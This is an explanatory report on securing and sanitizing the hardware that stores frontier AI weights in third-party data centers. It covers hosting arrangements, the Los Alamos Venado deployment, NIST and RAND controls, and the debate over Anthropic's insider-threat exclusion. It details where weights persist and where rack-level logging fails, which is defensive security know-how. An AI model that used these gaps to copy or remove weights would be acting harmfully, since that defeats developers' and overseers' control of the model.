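# Physical custody and sanitization of the hardware that holds frontier AI weights

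## Who holds the hardware when a frontier model runs in someone else's facility

Physical custody of an AI model means control over who can touch, open, move or remove the hardware that stores it. The developer that trained the model often lacks this control. Frontier models (the most capable of their time) need large numbers of specialised processors, and many customers want the model close to their own data, so it often runs in a data center operated by a cloud provider or a government body. Staff there replace failed drives, return faulty boards to the manufacturer and eventually remove the whole machine. Any of these parts may still hold some or all of the model. Custody protects the model while the hardware is in use, but once a part leaves the facility, protection depends on sanitization, which makes the data on that part infeasible to recover.

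### Weights and the memory that holds them

To run a language model, a computer converts the user's text into numbers and combines them with a much larger set of fixed numbers, called weights, in a long calculation that predicts the next piece of text. The developer trains the model by repeatedly adjusting the weights against a huge body of text until the predictions improve, which can take thousands of processors several months.

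Running the finished model takes far less: the weights, software to perform the calculations in the right order, and enough processors. The software follows widely known designs, and the weight files usually come with a description of how they fit together. So whoever copies the weights can run the model without the developer's permission, safety filters, or any record of use reaching the developer. Copying also leaves the original in place, so the developer has no missing file to notice.

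The size of the files matters for custody because it determines whether one device can hold the whole model. A model with one trillion weights, at two bytes each, fills two terabytes, which fits on a single data-center drive. Accelerators (processors built for AI work, usually graphics processing units or GPUs) hold less. If each has 96 gigabytes of memory, the software has to split the weights across at least 21 of them.

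Starting such a model involves copying its weights several times. They begin as files on drives, often in a storage system that many servers share, and a server may first copy them to a local drive. The server then reads them into its main memory and sends each accelerator its share over an internal link. The accelerator keeps that share in high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips in the same package as the processor, because it rereads the weights for every piece of text it produces. None of these steps automatically removes the earlier copy. One running model can therefore occupy shared storage, local drives, the main memory of several servers and the HBM of dozens of accelerators at once, and a service with many users runs many copies of the model.

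Whether those copies survive a power cut depends on the type of memory. Main memory and HBM are both DRAM, which is volatile. It stores each bit as a small electric charge that leaks away unless the chip keeps refreshing it, so it loses its content after the power goes. Solid-state drives and hard disks are non-volatile, so a drive pulled from a rack and left on a shelf will normally still hold its part of the model months later.

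A part's name does not always show whether it keeps data without power. Magneto-resistive random-access memory (MRAM) works much like ordinary RAM but keeps its content when the power is off. The US National Security Agency's *Storage Device Sanitization Manual* (2026), written for the agency's own staff and contractors, therefore puts MRAM under the same instructions as solid-state devices.

Deleting a file does not sanitize the hardware that holds it, because on most systems deletion only marks the space as free, and the data stay until something else overwrites them. *Guidelines for Media Sanitization*, from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), treats sanitization as a process that makes access to the data "infeasible for a given level of effort". The level of effort matters because a treatment that defeats ordinary recovery software may not defeat a laboratory that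 can take chips apart. The NIST and NSA rules differ in how much effort sanitization must withstand.

### The parties

Five kinds of organization come into contact with the hardware or have a stake in it. The developer owns the weights. The host operates the facility and the machines in it. If a government agency uses the system, it also sets the system's security rules. The manufacturer of the servers or accelerators expects to get failed ones back under a normal warranty. A disposal contractor collects retired equipment and shreds it, recycles it or prepares it for resale.

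The parties' interests overlap only in part. A government customer worries first about its own data, which are stored on the same drives as the weights. A host would like to reuse or sell working equipment, and a manufacturer wants faulty boards returned so it can find out why they failed. Some companies fill more than one role. Google develops its own models and runs a cloud, so a Google model in a Google data center raises few of the problems that an OpenAI model raises in another company's data center.

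### Four hosting arrangements

Cloud providers sell computing by region, meaning a group of data centers that customers use as one location. Three of the four common arrangements are different kinds of region. The table describes the usual case, but individual contracts can differ, and a provider may lease a building or some of its equipment from another company.

| Arrangement | Who owns the hardware | Who operates it | Who can normally enter |
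|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial cloud region | Cloud provider | Cloud provider | The provider's staff and contractors |
| Government cloud region | Cloud provider | Cloud provider | Provider staff who have passed extra screening |
| Classified region that a cloud provider runs | Usually the cloud provider | Cloud provider, under the government's security rules | People with security clearances and a reason to be there |
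| Government-owned machine | The government | A government body or its contractor | People whom the facility has cleared or escorts |

In a commercial region, the developer is one of many tenants. It rents servers, loads its weights and manages everything through software, and its employees have no routine reason to visit the building. A government region works much the same way, but the provider keeps it separate and reserves it for agencies and their contractors. It suits sensitive but unclassified work, such as that done on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's general AI platform. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026) describes the platform as secure but unclassified, and OpenAI's *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026) announces a custom version of ChatGPT for it.

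A classified region has no connection to the public internet, and the provider's own technicians need clearances to work in it. The developer can still keep a good deal of control over the software. For example, OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* says that its February 2026 agreement with the Pentagon is for cloud-only deployment, and that OpenAI runs the safety software around the model, including classifiers (programs that screen inputs and outputs) that it can update. OpenAI still needs a host for the model, however. Engadget's *OpenAI strikes a deal with the Defense Department* noted at the time that OpenAI's models were not yet on Amazon's cloud, which the government uses.

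When a model runs in someone else's facility, control over the software is easily confused with custody of the hardware. A developer that updates classifiers inside a classified region can learn something about how people use its model, but doing so gives it no information about where a technician put a failed drive.

### OpenAI's o3 on Venado

The best-documented government-owned case is Venado, a supercomputer in New Mexico. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced on 30 January that it would install OpenAI's latest o-series models on it. These are reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering. The plan from the start was to move Venado to a classified network, where researchers from the three nuclear weapons laboratories, Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, would share it. OpenAI's *Strengthening America’s AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories*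 (2025), published the same day, adds that OpenAI would work with Microsoft on the deployment and that OpenAI researchers with security clearances would consult on AI safety.

Even this one machine involves several organizations. The government owns Venado, but a contractor, Triad National Security, manages Los Alamos National Laboratory for the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department in charge of the nuclear stockpile. According to the laboratory, the computer company HPE designed and built the system at its plant in Wisconsin. The processors come from NVIDIA.

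OpenAI carried the weights to the laboratory physically instead of sending them over a network. In BG2's *Inside OpenAI Enterprise*, an interview with the heads of engineering and product for OpenAI's developer platform, one of the two recalled, "We literally had to bring the weights of the model physically into their supercomputer." This first-hand account from the developer settles how the weights arrived. Joshua Keating, who visited the laboratory for Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer*, reports that OpenAI's people came in May 2025 with armed security and carried the weights in locked metal briefcases. Keating is the only source for the month and the briefcases.

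If the story is right, the briefcases held one or more storage devices with a copy of a frontier model on them, and custody of those devices is a small problem of its own. Neither account covers what happened to them after the installation.

Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced on 28 August that Venado was running o3, after a move to the classified network "earlier this year". The parallel NNSA (2025) statement uses only the term "o-series", but the OpenAI interview also names o3. Keating dates the move to August, which is compatible with the laboratory's account. Together with the May delivery, this timing suggests that the weights were on Venado for weeks or months before it became a classified system. Once a machine has processed classified data, its drives come under the rules for classified media, and the laboratory cannot simply return them to OpenAI or HPE.

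The laboratory says the machine has 2,560 Grace Hopper modules, each combining an ordinary processor with an accelerator, and 920 modules with only ordinary processors. The launch statement does not identify which modules run o3, and the model may not occupy all of them. Anyone who later had to account for the weights would need a list of the modules used, or would have to assume that any module might have held them.

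OpenAI is badly placed to draw one up. In the same interview, its representative said that the company does "not have much visibility" into what the laboratory does with the model. Usage data stay inside the laboratory's systems, and OpenAI hears about the work through the feedback that researchers choose to give. Visitors may not bring phones into the environment. According to Vox, a Los Alamos supercomputer now lasts around three to five years, down from five to six. Venado dates from 2024, so on that schedule the laboratory would retire it between 2027 and 2029.

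### After the agreements of May 2026

Venado cannot safely be called the first classified system to run a commercial frontier model for long-term use, because Anthropic's Claude also reached classified networks, through Palantir's Maven software, before Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. These were individual deals, but on 1 May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with a group of companies.

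Eight companies have AI agreements with the Pentagon for its classified networks, though news reports differ on the number. Martin (2026), in *Pentagon inks deals with AI giants, but not Anthropic*, counted seven. Breaking Defense explained in an update the same day that the morning's press release named seven companies and the Pentagon added Oracle a few hours later. The current text of *Classified Networks AI Agreements*, from the War Department (the Pentagon's current name for itself), lists SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. Senator Warren's office lists the same eight in its *Letter to DoD re AI contracts* (2026) and notes that SpaceX now includes xAI, the developer of the Grok models.

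The agreements cover networks at Impact Level 6, which handle secret data, and Impact Level 7, a semi-official label for the most highly classified systems. They do not add eight new sets of weights in eight new places, since Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle matter here mainly as hosts. Reflection is a startup that makes open-source models. When a developer publishes its weights, their theft is no longer a concern, but the government's data on the same drives still needs protection. The hard cases are closed models on another organization's hardware.

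Not every agreement meant a working system. Some of the eight were still finalizing contracts on the day, and the announcements gave no dates for the models' availability. By September, however, military users of Maven were working with both ChatGPT and Grok, and the suppliers and deployment methods varied by workspace, according to *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026). Classified deployment seems to have gone from a handful of special projects to an ordinary line of business in under two years. The announcements do not show how many racks that involves or who owns them.

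### What the developer cannot see

When a drive fails in a classified region and a cleared technician removes it, the drive may hold a complete copy of the weights alongside classified data. The host cannot send it to the developer, who has no right to the classified data. The developer can send an engineer to watch the drive being shredded only if the engineer has the right clearance and the facility agrees to the visit. Clearances alone do not solve this. The OpenAI researchers in the Los Alamos agreement had clearances for consultations on safety, and the public terms give them no role in retiring hardware.

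The developer owns the weights throughout and has the most to lose if someone copies them, but it may never see the devices that hold them or know how many there are. It relies on the host's records for what it knows about those devices, and it has the most leverage to demand good records before it delivers the weights.

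## Controlling who can reach the racks

A developer that cannot enter the data center depends on the host to control who does. Hosts control access in layers, each admitting fewer people than the one outside it. The inner layers matter more for protecting weights, because the outer ones mostly keep out strangers, and the people best placed to take a drive already have a badge that gets them past those.

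### From the fence to the server case

The site is the fenced land around the building, where guards check vehicles and compare names with a list of expected visitors. At the building itself, people pass a reception desk and often a vestibule with two doors that never open together, so that one badge admits one person. Entering the data hall, the room with the servers, usually requires a second proof of identity, such as a PIN or a fingerprint. Inside the hall, a cage of locked mesh may separate one customer's racks, the cabinets that hold the servers, from everyone else's. A technician has to open a server's metal case, called the chassis, to reach an accelerator or a memory module. Drives are easier to reach because many servers hold them in trays that slide out of the front without tools, so the rack door is the last barrier.

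Access normally starts with a request that gives the person's name, the reason, the areas and an end date. Once whoever is responsible for those areas approves it, the person's badge opens only those doors until that date. The system logs the badge number, door and time at each use. The log shows only that the badge was used, so the host needs video to show who was carrying it.

Access records are often less complete at the racks than at the entrance to the hall. A host may log every entry to the hall and still lock its racks with mechanical keys, and many racks ship with locks that all take the same key. Someone who enters the hall to fix a network fault can open any of those racks without leaving a record. Electronic rack handles solve this by reading a badge and recording each opening. The host can also fit the chassis with a switch that registers when the cover comes off, or a numbered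 seal that breaks when it does.

### What the NIST controls require

NIST's SP 800-53, a catalog of security controls, turns these practices into requirements. Federal agencies must apply it to their systems. Cloud providers that sell to agencies meet a version of it through FedRAMP, the government's authorization program for cloud services. Classified systems use the same catalog but have separate rules for selecting controls. A developer in a commercial cloud region isn't automatically entitled to these controls, but can write them into its contract.

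| Control | What the host must do |
|---|---|
| PE-2, physical access authorizations | Keep an approved list of people who may enter, issue their credentials, review the list at set intervals and remove anyone who no longer needs access |
| PE-3, physical access control | Check authorization at the doors, log entries, escort visitors, count the keys, and change locks when a key goes missing or its holder leaves |
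| PE-6, monitoring physical access | Watch for physical incidents, review the access logs at set intervals and after specified events, and pass the findings to the incident response team |
| PE-16, delivery and removal | Authorize and record the components that enter and leave the facility |
| MP-2, media access | Limit which people can handle storage media |
| MP-4, media storage | Keep media in secure, controlled areas and protect them until someone sanitizes or destroys them |
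| MA-5, maintenance personnel | List the approved maintenance people and firms, check that unescorted technicians have the required access, and assign a qualified supervisor to the others |

NIST leaves the host or the agency to decide how often to review the access list, which doors need a log and which types of component need a removal record. A facility that listed only whole servers could comply with PE-16 without recording the removal of loose drives. An assessor needs these definitions to interpret the logs.

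NIST sorts the controls into low, moderate and high baselines, and the high baseline adds two requirements that matter here. The host must control and monitor access to the rooms that hold the system, as well as to the building. If a technician lacks the required clearance, the host must first sanitize the volatile memory and remove or disconnect the non-volatile storage, and a cleared and technically qualified person must then escort the technician. On an accelerator server, this means shutting the model down and pulling the drives before the technician starts. If the host cannot do that for some component, it must define another safeguard.

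However, two of the measures that apply at the rack, lockable casings and a set retention period for video, are optional and not part of any baseline. The high baseline requires a tamper protection program, but the host chooses the methods and need not put a switch or a seal on each chassis. A host can therefore meet the high baseline without keeping a record of who opened a particular server.

### What ICD 705 accreditation adds

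Intelligence Community Directive 705 (ICD 705) requires agencies to keep sensitive compartmented information (SCI) in an accredited facility, known as a SCIF. SCI is intelligence that people can access only with a separate approval on top of a security clearance.

Accreditation also requires government approval of the room itself. An accrediting official, acting for the head of an intelligence agency, approves the plans before construction and the finished facility after an inspection. The specification covers walls, doors, locks, alarms, soundproofing and every duct or cable that crosses the perimeter. It also requires a review of emanations, the electromagnetic signals that equipment gives off, which an eavesdropper may be able to read. Phones and other personal electronics stay outside unless the official allows them.

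Whether someone may enter is a separate decision. A government authority grants the clearance and the SCI access. The facility's security officer then confirms both, along with the need for the visit, before admitting anyone unescorted. Visitors without SCI access need an escort, and staff must put classified material out of sight first. A cloud provider may employ the security officer, but it cannot grant SCI access to its own technicians, and the developer has no say in who enters.

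ICD 705 applies only to SCI, so a region for secret data may operate under other rules for classified storage. The same model can run under both sets of rules. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic listed Amazon's Secret and Top Secret clouds as the places that run Claude Gov, its version of Claude for national security work. Accreditation also leaves control of the racks largely to the host. A technician with the right approvals may work on a rack alone unless the facility has its own two-person rule, and the directive does not require anyone to count copies of a model's weights.

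### Who decides in each hosting arrangement

The table gives the usual pattern for the four hosting arrangements. A customer that rents a whole building can negotiate more.

| Arrangement | Who authorizes entry | Who does hands-on work | What the developer can require or inspect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial cloud region | The provider | Provider technicians, with contractors and manufacturers' engineers when needed | Contract terms and independent audit reports; rarely a visit |
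| Government cloud region | The provider, applying the government's screening rules | Screened provider staff | Contract terms, plus whatever the provider or agency shares from the FedRAMP assessment |
| Classified region that a cloud provider runs | The provider's security officer, under government authority | Cleared provider technicians | Contract terms and unclassified statements; a visit only by cleared staff, with the facility's consent |
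| Government-owned machine | The facility's security office | The facility's staff or contractor, with cleared or escorted vendor engineers | Only what the agreement with the government grants |

In all four arrangements, the developer's rights come from its contracts. The most useful terms to ask for are dedicated machines that the host identifies by serial number, notice whenever someone opens one, a minimum retention period for logs and video, and visits by an independent assessor who holds any clearance the building requires. Audit reports such as SOC 2, an accounting firm's examination of a service provider's controls, are a weaker substitute because the auditors test a sample of controls across the provider's operations and have no reason to learn which racks hold a particular customer's model.

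### RAND's security levels

The most detailed public benchmark for a contract like this comes from the research organization RAND. RAND (2024) used interviews with 32 experts to define five security levels for model weights, from SL1, which should stop amateurs, to SL5, which should stop most top-priority operations by the most capable states.

An ordinary cloud data center is enough for RAND's first two security levels, SL1 and SL2. SL2 requires guards, authorized entry and a visitor log, and RAND treats a standard cloud provider as meeting the requirement for guarded, restricted entry. But SL2 does not cover insider threats, which RAND calls one of the biggest risks for a system at that level.

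SL3 does cover them, and its physical requirements are much more specific. Every route from a public space to the machines must pass at least two locked entrances or staffed checkpoints. Guards sweep the premises for intruders (e.g. hourly) and for unauthorized devices (e.g. monthly). The developer or a high-end security firm, not the building's owner, handles physical security. Testers try to break in. The machines that store the weights cannot be shared with other organizations. RAND also calls for a cloud network reserved for sensitive data, such as Amazon's GovCloud rather than its standard service. By that measure, a normal commercial region can meet SL2 at most.

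SL4 adds more guards, meticulous logs of all access and a ban on devices near the equipment. At SL5 nobody enters without supervision, staff routinely inspect devices, and protection meets the government's rules for top secret sensitive compartmented information (SCI). RAND wrote in 2024 that no one could yet achieve SL5.

The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed more about the higher levels. Some thought SL3 would be enough against any attacker, while others doubted that any system could seriously hinder the strongest states. Another difficulty is that RAND wrote its measures for AI companies to implement themselves. It considered models that a separate organization runs on its own premises, but the developer can then only ask that organization for hourly sweeps.

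RAND also warns that strong defenses against one kind of attack do not make up for weak defenses against another. Good passwords, for example, would not stop a physical break-in. RAND's catalog of real attacks includes a 2007 report that masked thieves had stormed a Chicago colocation center (a building where several companies keep their servers), and not for the first time.

### What data center standards leave out

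The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) compares widely used standards, including SP 800-53, ISO 27001 and SOC 2, with the needs of a site that trains frontier models. It concludes that the standards work well in the environments they were written for, but that these don't include AI training. The main gap in physical security is protection against emanations, which the standards rarely recommend enough of outside classified facilities. The analysis also warns that capable states may attack a building's operational technology, such as its power and cooling controls.

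The foundation recommends starting from NIST's high baseline and documenting what else AI hardware needs. Rack locks and video retention would be sensible additions because the baseline omits them. So would a switch or seal on each chassis, because the baseline requires tamper protection but doesn't specify how to provide it. The analysis covers only sites with a single owner and a single tenant. The foundation acknowledges that other ownership models add complications, and a host that runs another company's model is a harder case.

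*Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, draws on 21 experts. It finds that no security standard exists specifically for AI data centers and that defenses are weakest where several vendors share responsibility. The attacks it considers neglected include tampering with servers, cables or cooling equipment before installation, and side-channel attacks, in which someone measures a chip's power use or emissions to infer secrets such as encryption keys.

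IAPS also argues that weights are unusually defensible because files of several terabytes are hard to move out unnoticed. This is true over a network, but file size offers little protection against a technician, who can carry a drive of that capacity in a pocket.

### The dispute over cloud staff

The fullest public argument about whether a developer can promise to protect its weights from the people who run the building that houses them concerns Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. Under the May 2025 version, models held to the ASL-3 standard (AI Safety Level 3) would be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". Those attackers included corporate espionage teams but not "sophisticated insiders", meaning insiders who have persistent access to systems that process weights, or who can request temporary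 access.

Habryka (2025) argued in a November LessWrong post, *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, that the company was probably breaking this promise. Amazon, Google and Microsoft offer Claude in many regions, so its weights are presumably in many ordinary data centers. Habryka thought it unlikely that Anthropic could view the camera feeds there or had entry logs that the provider could not alter. Even if it could view the feeds, it could hardly confirm that the cameras covered the right machines. An executive at one of these companies could therefore order an espionage team to take the weights and give it as much time with the servers as it needed. Habryka thought a competent team would then succeed without much difficulty.

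Habryka thought this theft was unlikely. He put the chance that any of the three companies would consider an attempt worth the risk within a year at about 6 percent, and compared the scandal that would follow to Volkswagen's emissions fraud. He objected because Anthropic had promised in writing to be robust against such an attack.

Two Anthropic employees replied. Jason Clinton, the deputy chief information security officer, wrote that the company applies ASL-3 protections in every environment, including clouds, but that he could not discuss particular partners. According to Habryka, Clinton later added that the exclusion of sophisticated insiders addressed the criticism. Holden Karnofsky also considered the scenario out of scope and doubted that these companies have teams whose job is to steal from partners. He took "insider" to include people at partner companies who have authorized access,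 citing the US cybersecurity agency's definition.

Habryka objected that this would exempt 2,000 to 3,000 people, when a reader of the policy would expect 50 to 100. Karnofsky answered that he had meant people authorized to access the weights themselves, and that he did not believe thousands of people at partners had that access. He was unsure why the policy referred to systems rather than weights.

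This clarification weakens the defense. If the exclusion covers only people authorized to access the weights, Anthropic still has to be able to stop a data center manager who can walk up to the server but lacks that authorization. Karnofsky guessed, without much confidence, that such a person would find theft quite difficult. Amazon's Nitro servers give this guess some technical support, because they are designed so that no Amazon employee has a login that reaches customer data. That design does less to stop someone who opens the machine and attacks its memory. Habryka pointed to Anthropic's own paper on protecting models while they run. According to the post, most of the paper's recommendations are not yet standard practice in data centers.

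Habryka has the better case on the wording. The policy's changelog justifies the May 2025 exclusion by the "relatively small number of employees" who might be capable of theft, a phrase that doesn't fit the staff of three cloud providers well. It is less clear how much the gap matters in practice, because a provider would lose a great deal if a theft were discovered.

Anthropic has since rewritten the policy, but the ambiguity remains. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic still aims to protect ASL-3 weights from corporate espionage and still excludes insiders with access to systems that process those weights. It says defending against such insiders would take more investment than it has made so far. The report mentions physical attacks as a category, but the ten notable controls it lists concern accounts, devices, software and networks. One of them limits how fast data can leave over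 the network, which would not hinder someone physically removing a drive. Anthropic (2026) had mentioned sweeps for intruders and physical red-teaming (staged break-ins) in non-binding plans from October 2024, without specifying whose premises it meant.

In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026, version effective 8 July), Anthropic says it will maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections. It recommends security roughly in line with RAND's SL4 only for the industry as a whole, and says it cannot commit to following its industry-wide recommendations on its own. At the threshold for automated research, those recommendations would also let companies under a credible safety regime stop treating each other as threats to their weights. Google and Microsoft could be among the companies no longer treated as threats.

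Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the old policy committed Anthropic to pause development and deployment if it could not put the required protections in place before a model reached the next capability level. The current policy makes no such general commitment, but it requires a designated officer to review major contracts, such as deployment partnerships, for consistency with the policy. That review is a good time to ask the host for better control of the racks.

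### Evidence an assessor should request

Nearly all the evidence comes from the host, so it is better at exposing careless staff or a lone thief than wrongdoing that involves the host's managers.

The most informative test is to follow real events from start to finish. An assessor can pick ten occasions when someone opened a rack that holds weights and request every record of each: the work order, the approval, the badge entries, the rack alarm, the escort log, the video, and the seal numbers before and after. The records should agree on who was there, when, and what they touched. Choosing some events from the rack alarms and others from the work orders helps, because a theft may appear in only one of the two.

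The access list should cover the hall and the racks separately and show the date of the last review. Comparing it with the personnel department's list of leavers takes an hour and often reveals former staff who still have access. The assessor should also ask who can program the badge system, since those people can give anyone access. Escort logs should record the names of both visitor and escort, with times in and out. The assessor can then check whether any escort signed for visitors in two rooms at once, which would mean that some visitors were unescorted.

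A host has to keep video for longer than the gap between its log reviews. If it keeps recordings for 30 days but reviews its logs every three months, the footage of most anomalies will be gone by the time it finds them. The cameras should also show which rack a person opened, which an aisle camera at the wrong angle will miss. The cameras themselves need protection too. RAND's list of attacks includes a breach at the startup Verkada that exposed 150,000 security cameras.

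Seals work only if someone other than the technician records the seal numbers and keeps unused seals locked up. The assessor can test rack alarms by asking the host to open a door without a work order and timing the response. In a classified facility, the assessor needs a clearance for most of these checks, and the video will probably never leave the building. A developer without a cleared assessor has to settle for a signed statement from the facility's security officer, which is stronger evidence if it gives dates, serial numbers and exceptions.

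Some signs that access control is failing are visible on a walk through the hall, such as a propped door, a borrowed badge or a rack key hanging from a hook. Others appear in the records, such as a badge used to enter twice with no exit in between, alarms that staff silence for a whole maintenance window, a camera outage that coincides with a gap in the log, or a drive listed in the inventory without a location. A year of logs with no exceptions is also suspicious, because people forget their badges and set off alarms by mistake, and the absence of such incidents suggests that nobody is recording them.

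## Listing every part that can retain weights

An access log can show that a technician opened a rack, but the host also needs a list of the rack's contents to tell whether a part is missing. Every later step uses that list. In the July 2025 draft of its current guidelines, NIST assumes that an organization already knows where its information is, and warns that one that doesn't "will likely lose control of some media".

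NIST advises organizations to assume that the storage in a system holds information at the system's level of sensitivity. An inventory should therefore start with every part that can store data, and the host should remove a part from it only for a stated reason. A developer can safely ignore a chip that is too small to hold weights, but a government customer with classified data on the same machine often can't, because even a few kilobytes of that data may matter.

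Each entry needs the part's manufacturer, model and serial number, its server and slot, whether it keeps data without power, and whether it encrypts that data. The model number matters because, according to NSA guidance, some hard disks and solid-state drives look identical at first glance. Enterprise hard disks made after 2012 may also be hybrids, which have flash memory on the circuit board as well as magnetic platters and need different treatment.

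### Inside the server

A typical current server from Supermicro (2025) has eight NVIDIA B300 accelerators, each with 288 gigabytes of HBM. It also has 32 main memory slots, eight data drive bays, two small boot drives, eight network cards and two data processing units (DPUs), which are cards with their own small computer that take network and storage work off the main processors. With every slot and bay full, the server has 60 parts with memory of some kind, not counting the flash chips on the circuit boards.

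| Part | Do weights reach it? | Does it keep data without power? |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerator HBM | Normally | No |
| Flash on the accelerator board | No, too small for a useful amount | Yes |
| Main memory (processor DRAM) | Normally | No |
| Local NVMe data drives | Normally | Yes |
| Boot drives | By accident, through swap files, crash dumps or stray copies | Yes |
| Management controller flash | Only by accident or misuse | Yes |
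| Network cards | In transit through buffers; the firmware flash is too small | Buffers no, flash yes |
| DPUs | In transit if they handle storage traffic; onto their built-in storage by accident | Memory no, storage yes |

Main memory often holds weights for much longer than loading requires. Linux, which runs most AI servers, keeps recently read files in free memory. Supermicro's *GPU SuperServer SYS-822GS-NBRT User's Manual* (October 2025) describes a similar server, with the slightly older B200 accelerator, that takes up to eight terabytes of main memory. A model of one or two terabytes could stay there in full long after each accelerator has loaded its share.

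The flash on an accelerator board is a much smaller concern. On one version of the H100, an earlier NVIDIA accelerator, the firmware chip holds one megabyte. An insider could hide an encryption key there, but a hundred gigabytes of weights would need 100,000 such chips.

The management controller is a small, separate computer on the motherboard that lets administrators restart and repair the server remotely. It often has several gigabytes of flash for firmware, drivers and diagnostic tools. That is enough to hold part of a model, but loading a model in the ordinary way never sends weights there.

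Boot drives need more care because swap files and crash dumps can put weights on them, even though nobody associates these drives with the model. When main memory runs short, the operating system can move some of the memory's contents to a swap file, often on the boot drive. When a program fails, the system may save the program's memory in a crash dump so that engineers can look for the fault. Many hosts turn swap off on AI servers because swapping slows the servers down, but engineers need crash dumps, and NVIDIA's debugging tools can include accelerator memory in them. The simplest remedy is to send all dumps to one encrypted drive and list that drive as holding weights.

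### Storage outside the server

Shared storage normally holds the master copy of the weights and retains it without power. To protect against drive failures, these systems store replicas on different drives or spread the data with enough redundancy to rebuild what a failed drive held. Many also take snapshots of the files at a given time, so a model can remain intact in last week's snapshot after an administrator deletes it.

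Backups contain the weights unless someone excludes them, and may be stored on tape in another building. The host has little reason to back up the weights, since the developer can usually deliver the model again. Excluding them from the backup schedule is easier than finding them on tape later.

Transfer media, such as the drives that OpenAI reportedly took to Los Alamos in briefcases, hold complete copies of the weights by design. They are usually disconnected, so software that scans the network for storage will not find them.

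Network switches are easy to overlook, but the InfiniBand switches that NVIDIA sells for AI clusters contain a solid-state drive with its own wipe command. Weights cross the switch whenever a server loads the model, but reach its drive only by accident, for example if an engineer records network traffic to diagnose a fault. Google Cloud's *Erase data*, a guide to wiping an appliance that runs on a customer's premises, gives a separate procedure for resetting the switch. It also warns that drives added to the appliance may not support its built-in sanitization. A parts list based on the original purchase order would omit those drives.

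### The statement of volatility

The NSA manual recommends asking the manufacturer for a statement of volatility for any memory that the host cannot identify. The manual describes this document as a list of "all of the volatile memories" in a product, but the non-volatile memories matter more because they keep data without power. Most manufacturers do list non-volatile parts, and some list few others.

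The documents page for Dell's *PowerEdge XE9680L*, a current GPU server, includes a statement of volatility that Dell updated in April 2025. Dell's *Statement of Volatility* (2021) for the PowerEdge XE8545, a server for NVIDIA's A100 accelerators, shows what to expect from such a document. It covers dozens of chips and gives the size and purpose of each, how data get in, and whether user programs or the operating system can write to it.

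The statement does not mention the accelerators or their high-bandwidth memory (HBM). It excludes options that Dell does not solder to the motherboard, with exceptions such as main memory and a storage controller. It lists a chip on the data drives' backplane but not the drives themselves. A host that used the statement as its inventory would miss the HBM and the data drives, which are the parts most certain to hold weights.

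Dell's list is still useful because it includes parts that few people would think of, such as a USB key inside the case and 8 gigabytes of flash for the management controller. It also includes 8 gigabytes of backup flash on the storage controller. The storage controller holds data in its own memory on the way to and from the drives, and copies that data to the flash if the power fails. Dell answers "No" to whether user programs or the operating system can write to this flash. That is literally correct because the controller does the writing, but the flash can still contain a user's data. Anyone who kept only the "Yes" rows would leave out a chip that may hold part of the weights after a power cut.

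Comparing statements of volatility is harder than reading one, partly because manufacturers disagree about what counts as losing power. The motherboard stores its settings in a small memory powered by a coin battery. Dell calls this memory non-volatile, as does the board maker BCM, whose *Statement of Volatility for HPM-GNRUAA-A1R Product* claims that the product has no volatile components. Supermicro's *Statement of Volatility (SOV)* (March 2023), issued for servers that Nutanix sells, calls the same kind of memory volatile. Both answers are defensible, because the contents survive unplugging the server but not removing the battery.

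Other differences have no such explanation. In the March document, Supermicro marks the BIOS flash, which holds the startup firmware, as containing user data. In a May statement for another Nutanix server, it marks both the BIOS flash and the platform controller hub, a support chip on the motherboard, as containing none. In November, it marks the hub as containing user data. In an August statement, Supermicro lists the processor as non-volatile, although Dell calls its processors volatile. Each of the four statements names a different responsible engineer, which may be the reason.

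Some statements are incomplete. In Supermicro's *Statement of Volatility (SOV)* for its AS-1116CS-TN server, the volatility column for the startup and management flash contains only "NO". One row is blank, and the statement omits main memory and drives. It also lists the management flash as holding no user data, but a 2021 Supermicro statement lists such flash as holding some. VIAVI, a maker of network test equipment, publishes that 2021 statement for its own products. Columns can also vary within one company. Dell's statement for its XR12 server includes instructions for clearing each memory, which its XE8545 statement lacks.

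A statement is therefore good evidence that a chip exists and weaker evidence about what it holds. If two statements conflict, the host should assume that the part keeps data until the manufacturer explains the difference in writing.

Getting a statement can also take time. Ole Benny, in *Letter of Vloatility*, asked on NVIDIA's developer forum for statements on two network cards that had been in a product for five years. The reply was that the company does not typically publish them there and that customers have to go through enterprise support or a sales representative. Before they would provide the document, support staff on Intel's forum asked a customer, AManu5, why it was necessary. NVIDIA (2025) does have a certificate of volatility for Jetson Thor, an embedded module for robots, which lists its 128 gigabytes of memory as volatile. A host needs the same kind of document for its accelerators,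 network cards and DPUs, and is most likely to get it by making it a condition of purchase.

### Counting the copies of one model

Suppose a developer stores each of a model's one trillion parameters (weights) in one byte, so a full copy takes one terabyte. The host runs the model on 32 servers, each of which holds one copy in accelerator memory and another on a local drive. Shared storage holds three more copies, and the two drives used to bring the model into the building are still in a safe.

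| Place | Copies | Devices | After the power goes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerator memory | 32 | 256 accelerators, each with an eighth of a copy | Lost |
| Local drives | 32 | 32 drives | Kept |
| Shared storage | 3 | 72 drives, if each replica spans 24 | Kept |
| Transfer drives | 2 | 2 drives | Kept |
| Total | 69 | 362 | 37 copies kept |

The workload depends more on the number of devices than on the number of copies, because the host has to sanitize and record each device separately. The figure of 72 drives in shared storage is an assumption, and a large storage system may spread three terabytes over hundreds of drives that also serve other customers.

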